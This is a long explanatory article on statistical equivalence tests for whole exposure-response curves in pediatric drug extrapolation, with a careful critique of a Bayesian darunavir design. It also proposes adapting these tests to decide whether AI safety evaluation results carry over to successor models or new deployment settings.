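# Whole-curve similarity tests for transferring AI safety evaluation results between models and deployment settings

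## Extrapolation from adults to children, and the same problem with AI models

Extrapolation means using evidence from one group or system to support a conclusion about another. Drug regulators rely on it when a medicine has been through large trials in adults and doctors want to give it to children. AI developers face a similar decision when they have tested one model at length and then replace it with a successor, or put the same model into a new product. In both cases, the existing evidence was expensive to collect, and someone must decide how much of it holds for the new case. The reference is the group, model or setting that supplied the evidence, and the target is the one to which the results may carry over.

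A whole-curve similarity test is a statistical aid to that decision. It compares how the reference and target respond across a range of conditions, rather than at one condition or on average, and supports reusing the older results only if the data make a gap above a fixed size unlikely. *A Novel Bayesian Extrapolation Design for Assessing Equivalence in Exposure-Response Curves* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposed one such test in pediatric medicine for comparing children with adults.

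### The regulators' framework

The current rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common technical standards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its edition in December 2024, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) brought the rules into effect in January 2025. EMA's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) defines pediatric extrapolation as a way of providing evidence that a drug is safe and effective in children when one can assume that the course of the disease and the expected response to the drug are "sufficiently similar" in the children and a reference population. The reference population is usually adults but can be other children.

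Even before the guideline, a 1994 US labeling rule, quoted in FDA slides on E11A, let adult trials support pediatric use. But agencies applied extrapolation differently, and Regulatory Focus (2024) reported that ICH blames those differences for a 7-to-10-year gap between a drug's approval for adults and the addition of pediatric information to its label.

Extrapolation from adults to children depends on similarity in the disease, the drug's pharmacology and the response to treatment. Similarity of disease covers its causes, diagnostic criteria and course, and may hold for only part of a disease. Many causes of heart failure differ between adults and children, but heart failure from dilated cardiomyopathy, a weakening and stretching of the heart muscle, is similar in both, so adult evidence can be used for that subgroup. Pharmacology covers how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and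 excretes the drug, and how the drug acts. Response to treatment is the drug's effect on the patient. If a drug works only through a receptor that infants lack in their first six months, it won't help them during that time, whatever its concentration in the blood.

That last example shows why giving children the same blood levels as adults is not enough. *Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling*, a review of dosing methods, cites an FDA count in which 20 of 86 trials in pediatric extrapolation programs did not lead to an approved use. The count is not a failure rate for extrapolation, because it mixes trials in which the drug failed to show a benefit with trials that never evaluated benefit properly, but it does show that the assumption of similarity needs checking.

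Regulators treat similarity as a matter of degree. EMA holds that whether adults and children are "sufficiently similar" is not simply a "yes or no" question, and the guideline replaces the categories of full, partial and no extrapolation with a continuum in how much new evidence the children's program must supply. *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development* (Fleming, Garnett and colleagues, 2022) describes three cases along this range. When researchers are highly confident that disease and response are similar, finding the dose that gives children the adult exposure can be enough. If the disease is similar but the response is uncertain, they can study how response changes with dose. When confidence in both is low, they generally need well-controlled trials in children.

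Reviewers can accept extrapolation despite known differences. Type 2 diabetes progresses differently in children, but FDA reviewers accepted adult data as relevant to two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, because the underlying disease process is similar. In this framework, a statistical test that ends in "similar" or "not similar" is only one piece of evidence, mainly about response, and cannot establish that two groups have the same disease.

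Full trials in children would make much of this unnecessary, but they are hard to run. Fleming and colleagues note that researchers may not enroll children unless the information can't be obtained without them, and many childhood diseases are rare. De Lisa, de Andres-Trelles and colleagues (2025), in *New medicines for childhood-onset systemic lupus erythematosus*, reviewed the 22 pediatric development plans that EMA's committee had agreed for this autoimmune disease since 2007. The main study in each plan called for 78 patients on average, only about 12 of them under age 12, and every randomized trial had to treat patients for at least 48 weeks. Companies had completed one plan. Some of the others stopped because the drug had failed in adults, so recruitment was not the only obstacle, but such small numbers make it hard to run a trial that doesn't rely on adult data.

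### The exposure-response curve

Exposure means how much drug reaches the body, which is not the same as the dose. Pharmacologists may measure it as the highest or lowest concentration in the blood, or as an average over time. An exposure-response curve gives the probability of a response at each exposure. For a response that either happens or does not, Cai and colleagues use the logistic curve:

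p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx)))

Here x is the exposure, p is the probability of response, and a and b are numbers estimated from data. The expression a + bx is the logarithm of the odds of a response, p/(1 − p). The odds are exp(a) at x = 0, and each additional unit of exposure multiplies them by exp(b). When b is positive, the curve is S-shaped and is steepest at x = −a/b, where p is 50%.

Cai and colleagues work with darunavir, an HIV drug. Their x is the base-10 logarithm of the inhibitory quotient, which is the drug level in the patient divided by the level that inhibits the virus by half. A response is at least a tenfold fall in the amount of virus in the blood by week 24. They recovered a = −2.83 and b = 1.41 for adults from a published FDA graph. With these values, the formula gives a response probability of about 19% at x = 1, 50% at x = 2, 80% at x = 3 and nearly 99% at x = 5.

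Changing a and b one at a time shows how each affects the curve. Suppose children had the same b as adults but an a of −3.535. Their curve would have the same shape but be shifted half a unit to the right, so they would need roughly three times the inhibitory quotient for the same chance of response. Now suppose they had the adult a but half the adult b. Both groups would have a probability of about 6% at x = 0, but at x = 5 the children's would be 67% and the adults' 99%. A comparison at a single low exposure would miss this difference, which is why Cai and colleagues test the largest gap between the curves over a chosen interval.

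### Why "no significant difference" does not show similarity

The usual statistical test starts from a null hypothesis of no difference. The p-value is the probability, if that hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05. When p is higher, they have only failed to find a difference, but they often write that there is none.

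Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, illustrate the mistake with heart rates in two small groups of people. The ordinary test gives p = 0.28, so the difference is not significant. If a difference of up to 3 beats per minute in either direction is too small to matter, the data are compatible both with no difference and with one large enough to matter, so we don't yet know whether the groups differ by a meaningful amount. The mistake also rewards poor studies, because measuring fewer people makes it easier to find "no significant difference".

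An equivalence test removes that reward by reversing the null hypothesis. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest difference that still counts as similar. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the researcher needs enough evidence to reject it. The common version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference beyond the upper margin and the other to rule out a difference beyond the lower margin. The researcher declares equivalence only if both succeed. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margins. In the heart-rate example, a second data set with many more measurements passes with the same margin of 3 beats.

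The reversal also changes what the two kinds of statistical error mean. A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. In an ordinary test for damage to a language model, such as the one in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), this means reporting a decline when the model is as accurate as before. In a similarity test, it means declaring two curves similar when they differ by the margin or more. A type II error is then the failure to declare similar curves similar, and power is the probability of avoiding this error. For a pediatric drug, a type I error can mean treating children based on adult results that do not apply to them, while a type II error can mean further trials and a longer wait.

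Careless measurement also does more harm in equivalence tests. In a trial meant to show that one treatment beats another, poor measurement tends to hide the effect. EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that in an equivalence trial it makes the treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the chance of a type I error.

Cai and colleagues test the reversed null hypothesis with a Bayesian analysis, which expresses uncertainty about a and b as probabilities. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), also a draft, uses "prior" for the probability distribution of such numbers before a study and "posterior" for the distribution after it. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the likelihood, the part of the model that connects a and b to the data, to produce the posterior.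 A prior for the children's curve can draw on the adult results, which is called borrowing.

Each pair of values for a and b describes one possible curve for the children, so the posterior gives a probability distribution over curves. A computer draws curves from the posterior, and the share that stays within the margin of the adult curve estimates the probability of similarity. If 9,600 of 10,000 curves stay within it, the probability is 0.96, and a researcher who had set the threshold at 0.95 would declare similarity. The type I error rate is how often the whole procedure would declare similarity, over many trials, in children whose response differs from that of adults by the margin. It need not be 4%, because the 0.96 depends on one data set and one prior. Cai and colleagues estimate the error rate by simulating such trials.

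### The same decision with AI models

Developers often replace their AI models. They also put the same model in new software that lets it use tools or work in several steps, and they give it new standing instructions for each product. Some safety evaluations run automatically in minutes, but others need specialists to spend weeks attacking the model or reading long transcripts. Repeating all of them after every change would be slow and expensive, so it is tempting to assume that the old results still hold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already has a provision on "similarly safe" models.

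AI developers already claim on weak grounds that models perform equally well. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one stored at lower numerical precision to save memory) performs as well as the original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems and found them 0.58 percentage points apart. A test with a margin of 2 points would have needed about 2,730 problems to have a good chance of confirming that they were equivalent. Singh objects that readers cannot check the audited claims, but does not call any of them false.

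Large samples cause the opposite problem, because with more than 11,000 paired trials, as in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), an ordinary test will flag effects far too small to matter. An equivalence test handles both problems by comparing the difference with a margin instead of with zero.

Some AI researchers have begun to use such tests. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) studied how well models turn written rules into workflows. GPT-5.3-chat with some added processing steps matched GPT-5.2 to within 5 points over 635 rules, but this was a single average score for competence rather than safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) is more relevant. It compared models by themselves with the same models inside additional software, and only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence within 2 points on the measured benchmark.

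The nearest parallel to an exposure-response study is *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026). Speculative decoding speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft several words or word fragments ahead for the larger one to check. The study applied an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points, and separately fitted a logistic regression of safety on draft length. Draft length is an ordered setting that an engineer can adjust, much as a doctor adjusts a dose. The study did not test whether two such curves stay within a margin of each other along their whole length. No published study appears to have applied the design of Cai and colleagues to AI models.

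When the same approach is applied to AI models, the adult population corresponds to the predecessor model, or to the setting where developers have already tested a model, and the child population corresponds to the successor or the new setting. Exposure corresponds to an ordered test condition, such as the number of attempts an attacker makes or the severity of a request. The response is a harmful answer, which gives a harm-rate curve, or a refusal, which gives a refusal curve.

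This mapping still needs to be tested, and there are reasons to doubt parts of it. An inhibitory quotient of 100 is the same ratio in a child as in an adult, but "pressure level 3" is a label that an evaluator has attached to some prompts, and those prompts may put more pressure on one model than on another. A count of attempts is a safer measure. A drug's effect also usually grows with exposure, while a model might comply with mild requests, refuse moderate ones and then fail on extreme ones in an unusual format, a pattern that no logistic curve can fit. The strongest reason for doubt is that pharmacologists who borrow adult data can point to a shared disease and a shared mechanism before they treat any children. A developer whose successor model was trained differently has much less evidence of similarity, and so has less reason to include the predecessor's results in the prior.

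## Measuring similarity over a whole curve

To test whether two curves are similar, researchers need a measure of how far apart they are. Pediatric drug researchers long worked without one. Zhang, Travis and colleagues (2021) note in *Applying the Noninferiority Paradigm to Assess Exposure‐Response Similarity and Dose* that researchers used to judge similarity by looking at a plot of the adult and child curves. A trained reviewer can catch an odd shape that a formula would miss, but two reviewers can disagree about the same plot, and neither can state how often such judgments are wrong.

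### Plots and slopes

One comparison of this kind, for drugs that treat partial-onset seizures, changed US policy. These seizures begin in one part of the brain. FDA, the University of Maryland and a consortium of epilepsy specialists wanted to know whether each new drug still needed its own efficacy trial in children. They screened all approved antiepileptic drugs for those with efficacy trials in both adults and children. *Quantitative Analysis to Support Full Extrapolation of Efficacy in Children* (Mehrotra, 2016) lists eight such drugs, which act on the brain in several ways. *Role of Model-Informed Drug Development in Pediatric Drug Development* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) lists seven in the exposure-response analysis.

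The specialists judged that the disease process is similar in adults and in children aged 4 and over, excluding severe epilepsies such as Lennox-Gastaut syndrome. The team then compared how much each drug reduced seizures in adult and pediatric trials, and what blood concentrations the approved doses produced. They plotted the change in seizure frequency against concentration for adults and children and fitted models to the data. The plots looked similar, and Bi and colleagues report that the slopes did not differ significantly. The FDA concluded that a drug approved for adults with these seizures needs no efficacy trial in children aged 4 and over, only data on blood concentrations and long-term safety. It has since lowered the age to one month.

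The slope result is weak evidence by itself, since a non-significant difference does not show similarity. Comparing slopes also misses a difference in height, because two lines can be parallel and still far apart. *Exposure–response modelling approaches for determining optimal dosing rules in children* describes earlier studies of two of these drugs, topiramate and oxcarbazepine, that fitted log(Z + 110) as a straight line in the lowest steady concentration of the drug, where Z is the percentage change in seizure frequency. If the children's line ran 0.3 above the adults', a concentration that cut adults' seizures by 40% would cut the children's by only about 16%. The policy had better support than the slopes, since companies had already run efficacy trials in children for all of these drugs.

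### Three chosen exposures

Zhang and colleagues replaced the visual check with a noninferiority test, which is an equivalence test in one direction. It asks whether the data rule out that children respond worse than adults by the margin or more, and it ignores any difference in the children's favor. They applied it to clinical data for eight drugs. Kalaria (2024), in *Optimizing Pediatric Drug Development in Psychiatry*, gives the regression behind the method:

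log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × exposure + β₂ × population + β₃ × exposure × population

If population is 0 for adults and 1 for children, β₂ shifts the children's line up or down and β₃ changes its slope. The fitted model predicts the difference in response at any exposure, and the researchers compared that difference with the margin at three exposure levels. To measure uncertainty, they either resampled the raw data many times or drew coefficient values from a Bayesian posterior, then counted how often the children's response stayed within the margin.

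None of the drugs passed at all three levels. According to Kalaria, the best estimates suggested that children responded about as well as adults, but the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals fell beyond the margin. The trials had too few patients to rule out a meaningful difference. Kalaria concludes that the approach needs larger samples to be feasible and that its results depend on the chosen margin and decision threshold.

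Testing the whole curve does not solve the problem of small samples. The largest gap between two curves is at least as big as the gap at any three exposures, so a whole-curve test with the same margin is stricter. It does, however, cover the exposures in between. Cai and colleagues point out that similar curves imply similar values at selected exposures and similar summary statistics, but the reverse does not hold.

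### Three measures of the gap

Comparing two curves at chosen points can miss much of the difference between them. Suppose the reference curve has logit −2 + x and the target curve has logit −4 + 2x, where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, written earlier as a + bx. At x = 2, both curves give a probability of 50%. Both also average 50% over the interval from 0 to 4, because each curve falls as far below 50% to the left of x = 2 as it rises above 50% to the right.

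Yet at x = 0.94 the reference is 15 percentage points above the target (25.7% against 10.7%), and at x = 3.06 it is 15 points below (74.3% against 89.3%). The true gaps at x = 0, 2 and 4 are about 10, 0 and 10 points, so an evaluator who checked only those three values with a 12-point margin would, given enough data, find a pass at each.

Three measures cover the whole interval, from L to U. The reference and target probabilities at x are p_R(x) and p_T(x).

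- Maximum deviation: the largest value of |p_R(x) − p_T(x)| for x between L and U
- Area between the curves: ∫ |p_R(x) − p_T(x)| dx, from L to U
- Squared L2 distance: ∫ (p_R(x) − p_T(x))² dx, from L to U

Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence of regression curves*, developed similarity tests based on the maximum distance between two curves and on the integrated squared distance. Möllenhoff, Bretz and Dette (2019), in *Equivalence of regression curves sharing common parameters*, note that the same kind of test could use the area between the curves.

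The measures can differ on which of two pairs of curves is closer. The table compares the pair above with a pair of much steeper curves, one slightly to the right of the other, over the interval from 0 to 4.

| Logits of the two curves | Maximum deviation | Area between curves | Squared L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 + x and −4 + 2x | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.058 |
| −20 + 10x and −21.2 + 10x | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.023 |

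The steep curves almost coincide over most of the interval but are 29 points apart near x = 2.06. They are therefore the less similar pair by maximum deviation, but the more similar pair by the other two measures.

The area between the curves lets a long stretch of agreement offset a short stretch of serious disagreement. The area divided by the length of the interval is the average gap, which is 11 points for the first pair and only 3 for the steep pair. Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight, but not enough to prevent this. The steep pair has the same squared distance as two curves a constant 8 points apart. The squared distance is also hard to interpret, and few clinicians could say whether a value of 1 is too much. In one set of simulations, Dette and colleagues used 1 as the margin over doses from 0 to 4, which corresponds to a constant difference of half a unit in response.

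Both integrals also depend on how much flat curve the interval includes. If the interval for the first pair ran from −4 to 8 instead of 0 to 4, the average gap would fall by half, to about 6 points, because the curves nearly meet at both ends. The maximum deviation would stay at 15.

Maximum deviation doesn't account for how much of the exposure range a gap covers. Two curves that are 15 points apart at a single exposure get the same score as two that are 15 points apart everywhere. Area would be the better measure if the concern were the total number of extra failures across exposures that were all used equally often. But a patient takes a drug at one exposure, so a large gap there matters however well the curves agree elsewhere. The maximum is also in the same units as the response, which makes a margin easier to discuss.

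### Testing the maximum deviation

The estimated gap between two fitted curves is only a starting point, because it varies from sample to sample. Dette and colleagues set up an equivalence test for the true maximum deviation, with a margin of ε. The test has five steps:

1. Fit a curve to each group separately, and estimate how much individual responses scatter around it. The two curves may have different formulas.
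2. Compute the maximum deviation between the fitted curves.
3. If it is below ε, fit both curves again with the added condition that their maximum deviation must equal ε. This gives the pair of curves that best fits the data among those that only just count as different. If the observed gap is already ε or more, keep the original fits.
4. Simulate new data from the curves in step 3, with the same doses, the same numbers of patients and random scatter. Fit two new curves without the condition and record their maximum deviation. Repeat this many times.
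5. Find the value that only 5% of the simulated gaps fall below. Declare the curves similar if the observed gap is smaller than that value.

Simulating data from fitted curves in this way is called a parametric bootstrap. The condition in step 3 makes this an equivalence test. The test requires an estimate of how often a gap as small as the observed one would occur if the true gap were ε, whereas simulating from the original fits would show how much the estimated gap varies. The 2018 version assumes a continuous response with normally distributed scatter. For a yes-or-no response, the simulation would draw outcomes from the fitted probabilities.

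Dette and colleagues tried the test on a trial in which 369 patients with irritable bowel syndrome received a placebo or one of four doses. They compared men with women on a pain score in which higher values meant more improvement. The largest gap between the fitted curves was 0.178, on placebo. With a margin of 0.35, the gap had to be below 0.158 to pass at the 5% level and below 0.197 to pass at the 10% level. The curves therefore passed at 10% but failed at the usual 5% (p = 0.078), even though the trial had 369 patients and the observed gap was about half the margin.

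An older method is to draw a confidence band around the difference between the curves and conclude that they are similar if the whole band lies within the margin. This is stricter than necessary. In simulations with 20 patients per group and a true gap of half the margin, the band method detected similarity 19% of the time, compared with 40% for the bootstrap test.

### When the gap peaks in several places

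The test's error rate depends on the shape of the gap between the curves as well as its size. When the true maximum gap equals the margin, every declaration of similarity is a type I error. The rate of these errors approaches the intended 5% as the samples grow if the gap reaches its maximum at one exposure, but is usually lower if it does so at several. In simulations with 50 patients per group, Dette and colleagues found rates of about 5% with one peak, 2% with two and 0.1% with three. The rate was 0.3% when the gap was the same at every dose.

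Step 3 causes this. When the true gap has two equal peaks, random scatter makes one look higher than the other in each sample. The refitted curves then usually reach the margin at one peak and fall slightly short at the other. Data simulated from those curves produce smaller maximum gaps than data from the true curves would, because the maximum of two equally high noisy peaks tends to be larger than one peak alone. The cutoff is therefore too low, and the test declares similarity too rarely. Nearly equal peaks have much the same effect in samples of realistic size.

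Erring in this direction is safer because it leads to fewer false declarations of similarity, but it also reduces the test's power. The first pair of curves in the table has this shape, with equal peaks near 0.9 and 3.1, so a two-sided test of such curves would need more data than you would expect from its nominal error rate.

A more flexible curve also reduces the test's power. Dette, Koletzko and Bretz (2024), in *Testing for similarity of dose response in multi-regional clinical trials*, simulated trials with 450 patients, a margin of 0.10 and an intended error rate of 10%. When they estimated the steepness of each curve along with its other features, the test detected similarity in 32% of trials with a true gap of 0.07, compared with 67% when they treated the steepness as known. Möllenhoff and colleagues get a similar gain by assuming that the two curves share a parameter, such as the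 response to placebo. Both gains depend on how well these assumptions hold.

### Comparing a subgroup with everyone

The 2024 paper also compares a single region with the full population. For example, a drug company that runs one trial in several regions may want to know whether the overall result applies in Japan. The full population includes the Japanese patients, so the two groups are not independent. Dette, Koletzko and Bretz define the population curve as the average of the regional curves, weighted by each region's share of the population. They fit all the regional curves, compute the largest gap between one region's curve and the average, impose the margin on that gap, and bootstrap as before. A second version uses the largest gap over all regions to test in one step whether every region is similar to the full population.

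Comparing a region with the whole population understates how much it differs from the other regions, because the population average includes the region itself. With two regions, the gap between region 1 and the population is (1 − w) times the gap between the regions, where w is region 1's share of the population. If region 1 makes up 70% of the population, a 20-point difference between the regions shrinks to 6 points. A developer who compared one product with the average over all its products would understate the difference in the same way. Comparing two settings directly avoids this problem.

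To illustrate the method, Dette and colleagues randomly assigned the 369 patients with irritable bowel syndrome to three imaginary regions. The margin was 0.4. At the 5% level, none of the regions passed, and at 10% only "Europe" did, with 170 patients and a gap of 0.087. "Japan", with 58 patients, had a gap of 0.337. Because the assignment was random, there were no real regional differences, so every failure was a type II error.

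The paper also offers a way to report results without choosing a single margin. Researchers can start with a margin of zero, raise it step by step, and report the smallest value at which the curves pass the test. This does not inflate the type I error rate, because curves that pass at one margin also pass at any larger one. Someone must still decide whether that value is acceptable, since any two curves will pass if the margin is large enough.

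### One direction only

Cai and colleagues keep the maximum deviation but drop the absolute value. Their hypotheses are:

H₀: the maximum of p_adult(x) − p_child(x) over the interval is at least ε

H₁: the maximum of p_adult(x) − p_child(x) over the interval is less than ε

In this test, only exposures at which children respond less than adults count against similarity. The reason given is that practitioners mainly worry about a drug that works less well in children. The test uses the posterior probability that H₁ is true instead of the bootstrap.

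"Similar" now means "not much worse at any exposure". Children who responded 40 points better than adults at every exposure would pass. That may be acceptable when the response is a benefit, although such a large difference would cast doubt on whether the drug works the same way in both groups. When the response is a harm, a higher response is the concern, so the subtraction has to be reversed.

The one-sided test also removes one of the two peaks in the earlier example, where adults follow the curve −2 + x and children follow −4 + 2x. Only the peak near x = 0.9 counts, because above x = 2 the children respond more than the adults. Cai and colleagues compare the children with a single fitted adult curve, whereas the 2018 test by Dette and colleagues simulates new data for both groups. Ignoring the uncertainty in the adult curve does little harm after large adult trials, but it would matter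 if the reference group were small.

### Choosing the interval

The maximum gap between two curves depends on the range of exposures over which it is measured. Cai and colleagues distinguish the full range seen in adult studies from a narrower interval to be tested, which they write as [a, b] (here L to U, since a and b already stand for the coefficients of the curve). They leave the choice of interval to the clinical team and expect it to cover the steep part of the adult curve, where the drug's effect is most pronounced. Including that part also makes statistical sense, because if the children's curve is shifted to the right, the vertical gap is widest where the curves are steep. Even a large shift produces little gap where both curves are flat, near 0% or 100%.

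Narrowing the interval can make almost any pair of curves look similar. For the logits −2 + x and −4 + 2x, the maximum deviation is 0.15 between 0 and 4, 0.11 between 1.5 and 2.5, and 0.05 between 1.8 and 2.2. In the one-sided version, with adults on the first curve, the maximum deviation is zero between 2 and 4. In the irritable bowel trial, the gap of 0.178 between men and women occurred on placebo, and the fitted curves were less than 0.05 apart from dose 1 upward. Researchers interested only in patients who take the drug could defend starting the interval at dose 1, but only if they chose it before seeing the curves.

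A pass is no evidence that the curves are similar outside the tested interval. Widening the interval can raise the maximum difference between the curves but never lower it, so curves that stay within the margin inside the interval may exceed it just beyond the edge. Where there are no data from the target group, its fitted curve also depends entirely on the assumed formula. For example, an AI model's harm-rate curve could pass easily over 1 to 10 attempts per request, but that result would not show what happens when an attacker makes 100 attempts.

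## Borrowing adult data and calibrating the decision threshold

Using the one-sided test of Cai and colleagues in a trial first requires choosing the number of children n, the weight w that the prior gives to adult-based information, and the posterior threshold, which is the probability of similarity needed for a pass. They choose all three together by simulating trials under many combinations of values and keeping the combinations with acceptable error rates.

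### From expert judgment to a prior

Experts in pediatric pharmacology can often say how children would respond at a particular exposure, even though they may have no opinion about the coefficients a and b of a children's curve. The researchers therefore ask them about three exposures inside the tested interval. For each exposure, the experts estimate the deviation, which is the children's log odds of a response minus the adults'. They can give either a mean and a variance or quartiles, to which the researchers fit a normal distribution.

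For darunavir, Cai and colleagues made these judgments themselves. They tested the interval from 2.5 to 5 on the logarithmic exposure scale and chose exposures of 2.5, 3.125 and 4.375. They assumed that children would respond slightly less than adults at 2.5 and slightly more at the other two, with a difference of 5% of the adult log odds. The assumed response probabilities for children and adults were therefore 65.9% and 66.7% at 2.5, 84.0% and 82.9% at 3.125, and 97.1% and 96.6% at 4.375.

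The researchers then build the prior in four steps:

1. At each exposure, draw 1,000 deviations from the experts' distribution, add them to the adult log odds, and convert the results to probabilities.
2. Fit a logistic curve to these 3,000 synthetic points by least squares, using a Bayesian version of the method that gives a distribution for a and b instead of a single best value.
3. Approximate the distribution of each coefficient with a mixture of two normal distributions. This is the informative part of the prior.
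4. Combine it with a vague part, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 100.

The prior for each coefficient is then:

prior = w × informative part + (1 − w) × N(0, 100²)

Cai and colleagues call this the Robust Elicited Points Prior. "Robust" refers to the vague part. If the children's data conflict with the informative part, that part should have less influence on the posterior and the data should have more.

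The second step makes the informative part far narrower than the experts' uncertainty justifies. The experts' standard deviation describes how unsure they are about the true deviation. Treating 1,000 draws from the experts' distribution as 1,000 independent observations estimates its mean very precisely, however unsure the experts were. Using 10,000 draws would make the informative part about three times narrower still, without adding any information about children.

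The darunavir settings make this worse because Cai and colleagues set the experts' standard deviation at only 0.01. A rough calculation with their settings gives an informative part centered near a = −3.25 and b = 1.57, with standard deviations of about 0.002 and 0.001. Data from 45 children alone would leave standard errors of about 0.9 and 0.4. The informative part is effectively a single curve that stays within about 1 percentage point of the adult curve over the whole interval.

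### Curves exactly at the margin

To estimate the type I error rate, researchers must simulate children whose true curve differs from the adults' by exactly the margin, which is 0.2 for darunavir. Infinitely many curves meet this condition, because a logistic curve has two coefficients and fixing the largest gap at 0.2 leaves one of them free. For each slope b in some range, some value of the other coefficient, a, produces that gap.

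Two examples, calculated from the adult coefficients a = −2.83 and b = 1.41, show how different these curves can be. With a = −3.66 and b = 1.41, the children's curve is the adult curve shifted to the right, so their response is 20 percentage points lower than adults' at an exposure of 2.5 but only 2 points lower at 5. With a = 0.04 and b = 0.26, the children's curve is much flatter, and their response matches adults' at 2.5 but is 20 points lower near 4.4.

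A trial is more likely to miss the difference from the adults' curve when the children have the shifted curve than when they have the flat one. The shifted curve differs from the adults' mostly near one end of the interval, where only some patients' exposures fall, while the flat curve is well below the adults' over most of the interval. The type I error rate therefore depends on which margin-level curve the children have.

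Cai and colleagues order the curves with an index called η (eta), which runs from 0 to 1. They first exclude curves that rise above the adult curve anywhere in the interval. For each remaining curve, they multiply the area between it and the adult curve by the children's response probability at the lower end of the interval. Calling this product Q, they define:

η = (Q − smallest Q) / (largest Q − smallest Q)

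The smallest and largest values are taken across curves with the same maximum gap. This formula gives an η of about 0.2 for the shifted curve and close to 1 for the flat curve.

In the paper's simulations, the test declared similarity less often as η rose. The paper supports this pattern with experience and a check at five values of η, with 300 simulated trials for each, but does not prove it. If the pattern holds, type I error is highest at low values of η, where the test most often wrongly declares similarity. Power is lowest at high values, where the test is most likely to fail to declare similarity even when the true gap is below the margin.

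### Simulating the trials

The simulations give the hard cases extra weight. For type I error, Cai and colleagues use ten values of η from 0.1 to 0.95, with weights of 8, 4, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the two lowest values account for just over half of the simulated trials. For power, they add η = 1 and give the largest weights to the highest values, with η = 1 accounting for a third of the trials.

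Power also depends on how similar the curves really are. The simulated gaps between children and adults range from 0 to 0.18, and the most common, 0.06, occurs in about a third of the trials. A stated power of 70% is therefore an average over gaps of different sizes, mostly well below the margin.

Each simulated trial has five steps:

1. Choose a children's curve at random, using the weights.
2. Draw an exposure for each of the n children. Each child has an equal chance of falling inside the tested interval or in the rest of the adult range, which for darunavir runs from 0 to 5.
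3. Use the children's curve to decide at random whether each child responds.
4. Combine these data with the prior and estimate the posterior probability of similarity.
5. Declare similarity if that probability exceeds the threshold.

The share of simulated trials that end with similarity declared is the type I error rate when the true gap equals the margin, and the power when the gap is smaller.

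### Searching for a design

For darunavir, Cai and colleagues tried 150 combinations of six sample sizes from 40 to 64, five weights from 0.1 to 0.5, and five thresholds from 0.80 to 0.99. They aimed for a type I error rate of at most 20% and power of at least 70%, and only six combinations met both targets. Because simulated rates are imprecise, they also treated a design as admissible if it missed one target by up to 5 percentage points.

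The smallest design to meet both targets has 45 children, a weight of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.95. Its type I error rate is 16.5% and its power is 70.5%. The table shows the effect of changing the weight or threshold while keeping the sample size at 45.

| Weight w | Type I error, threshold 0.95 | Power, threshold 0.95 | Type I error, threshold 0.99 | Power, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
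| 0.1 | 16.5% | 70.5% | 5.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.3 | 28.5% | 83.0% | 8.5% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 43.5% | 83.5% | 15.5% | 60.0% |

At the 0.95 threshold, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 13 percentage points of power and 27 percentage points of type I error. Researchers need to simulate the error rate because a posterior probability of 0.95 does not imply a 5% error rate. Even at the lowest weight, the rate in the table is three times that. Borrowing probably explains part of the excess, but the search did not include a weight of zero, so the published results don't show how much.

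The rates are also less precise than they look. Cai and colleagues say they ran 1,000 simulated trials per combination, yet all but one of the 300 published rates are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 trials. With 200 trials, the standard error is about 2.6 points for the 16.5% rate and 3.2 points for the 70.5% rate, which is too large to tell whether the design's true power is above 70%. Chance may also explain why the same weight and threshold meet both targets with 45 and 50 children but not with 55, where the simulated power is 69%.

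### The darunavir data

The FDA approved darunavir for children aged 3 and over in December 2008. Cai and colleagues report that the decision was based on a sample of 64 children, and they asked whether the data from those children would have passed their similarity test. They reconstructed the children's curve with parameters a = −4.293 and b = 1.886. The largest gap between the curves in the tested interval was 0.0643, well below the margin of 0.2, and the curves passed the test.

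This is weaker evidence than a test on the children's own results. Cai and colleagues did not have each child's response, so they drew a curve through two points taken from a published FDA graph. They placed one point halfway between a group's median response and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. Placing it above the median raises the children's curve at lower exposures and shrinks the gap at 2.5, where the gap is largest. They took the exposures from FDA's review and generated the responses for the test. The pass shows that the method can accept data from a curve about 6 points away from the adults', but not that the children's real responses would have passed.

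The margin has a similar weakness. Cai and colleagues derived the 0.2 margin from the published adult and child curves, so the standard the children had to meet was based partly on their own results.

The choice of interval mattered less here than it might have. With the reconstructed coefficients, the gap grows to about 14 points (0.14) near an exposure of 1.6, outside the tested interval. That is more than twice the reported maximum but still below 0.2.

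The posterior probability is also somewhat overconfident, because the analysis treats the adult coefficients as exact even though Cai and colleagues read them off a graph.

### Average and worst-case error rates

A group of children has one true curve, and the error rate for that curve can be higher than the average of 16.5%. Cai and colleagues offer an optional stability check for this. They simulate trials for each margin-level curve separately and report the proportion with a type I error rate of at most 20%. They do the same for power, using curves with a true gap of 0.06. These are the results for a weight of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.95:

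| Children | Margin-level curves with type I error of at most 20% | Curves 6 points apart with power of at least 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 36% |
| 45 | 100% | 54% |
| 50 | 90% | 100% |
| 55 | 20% | 100% |
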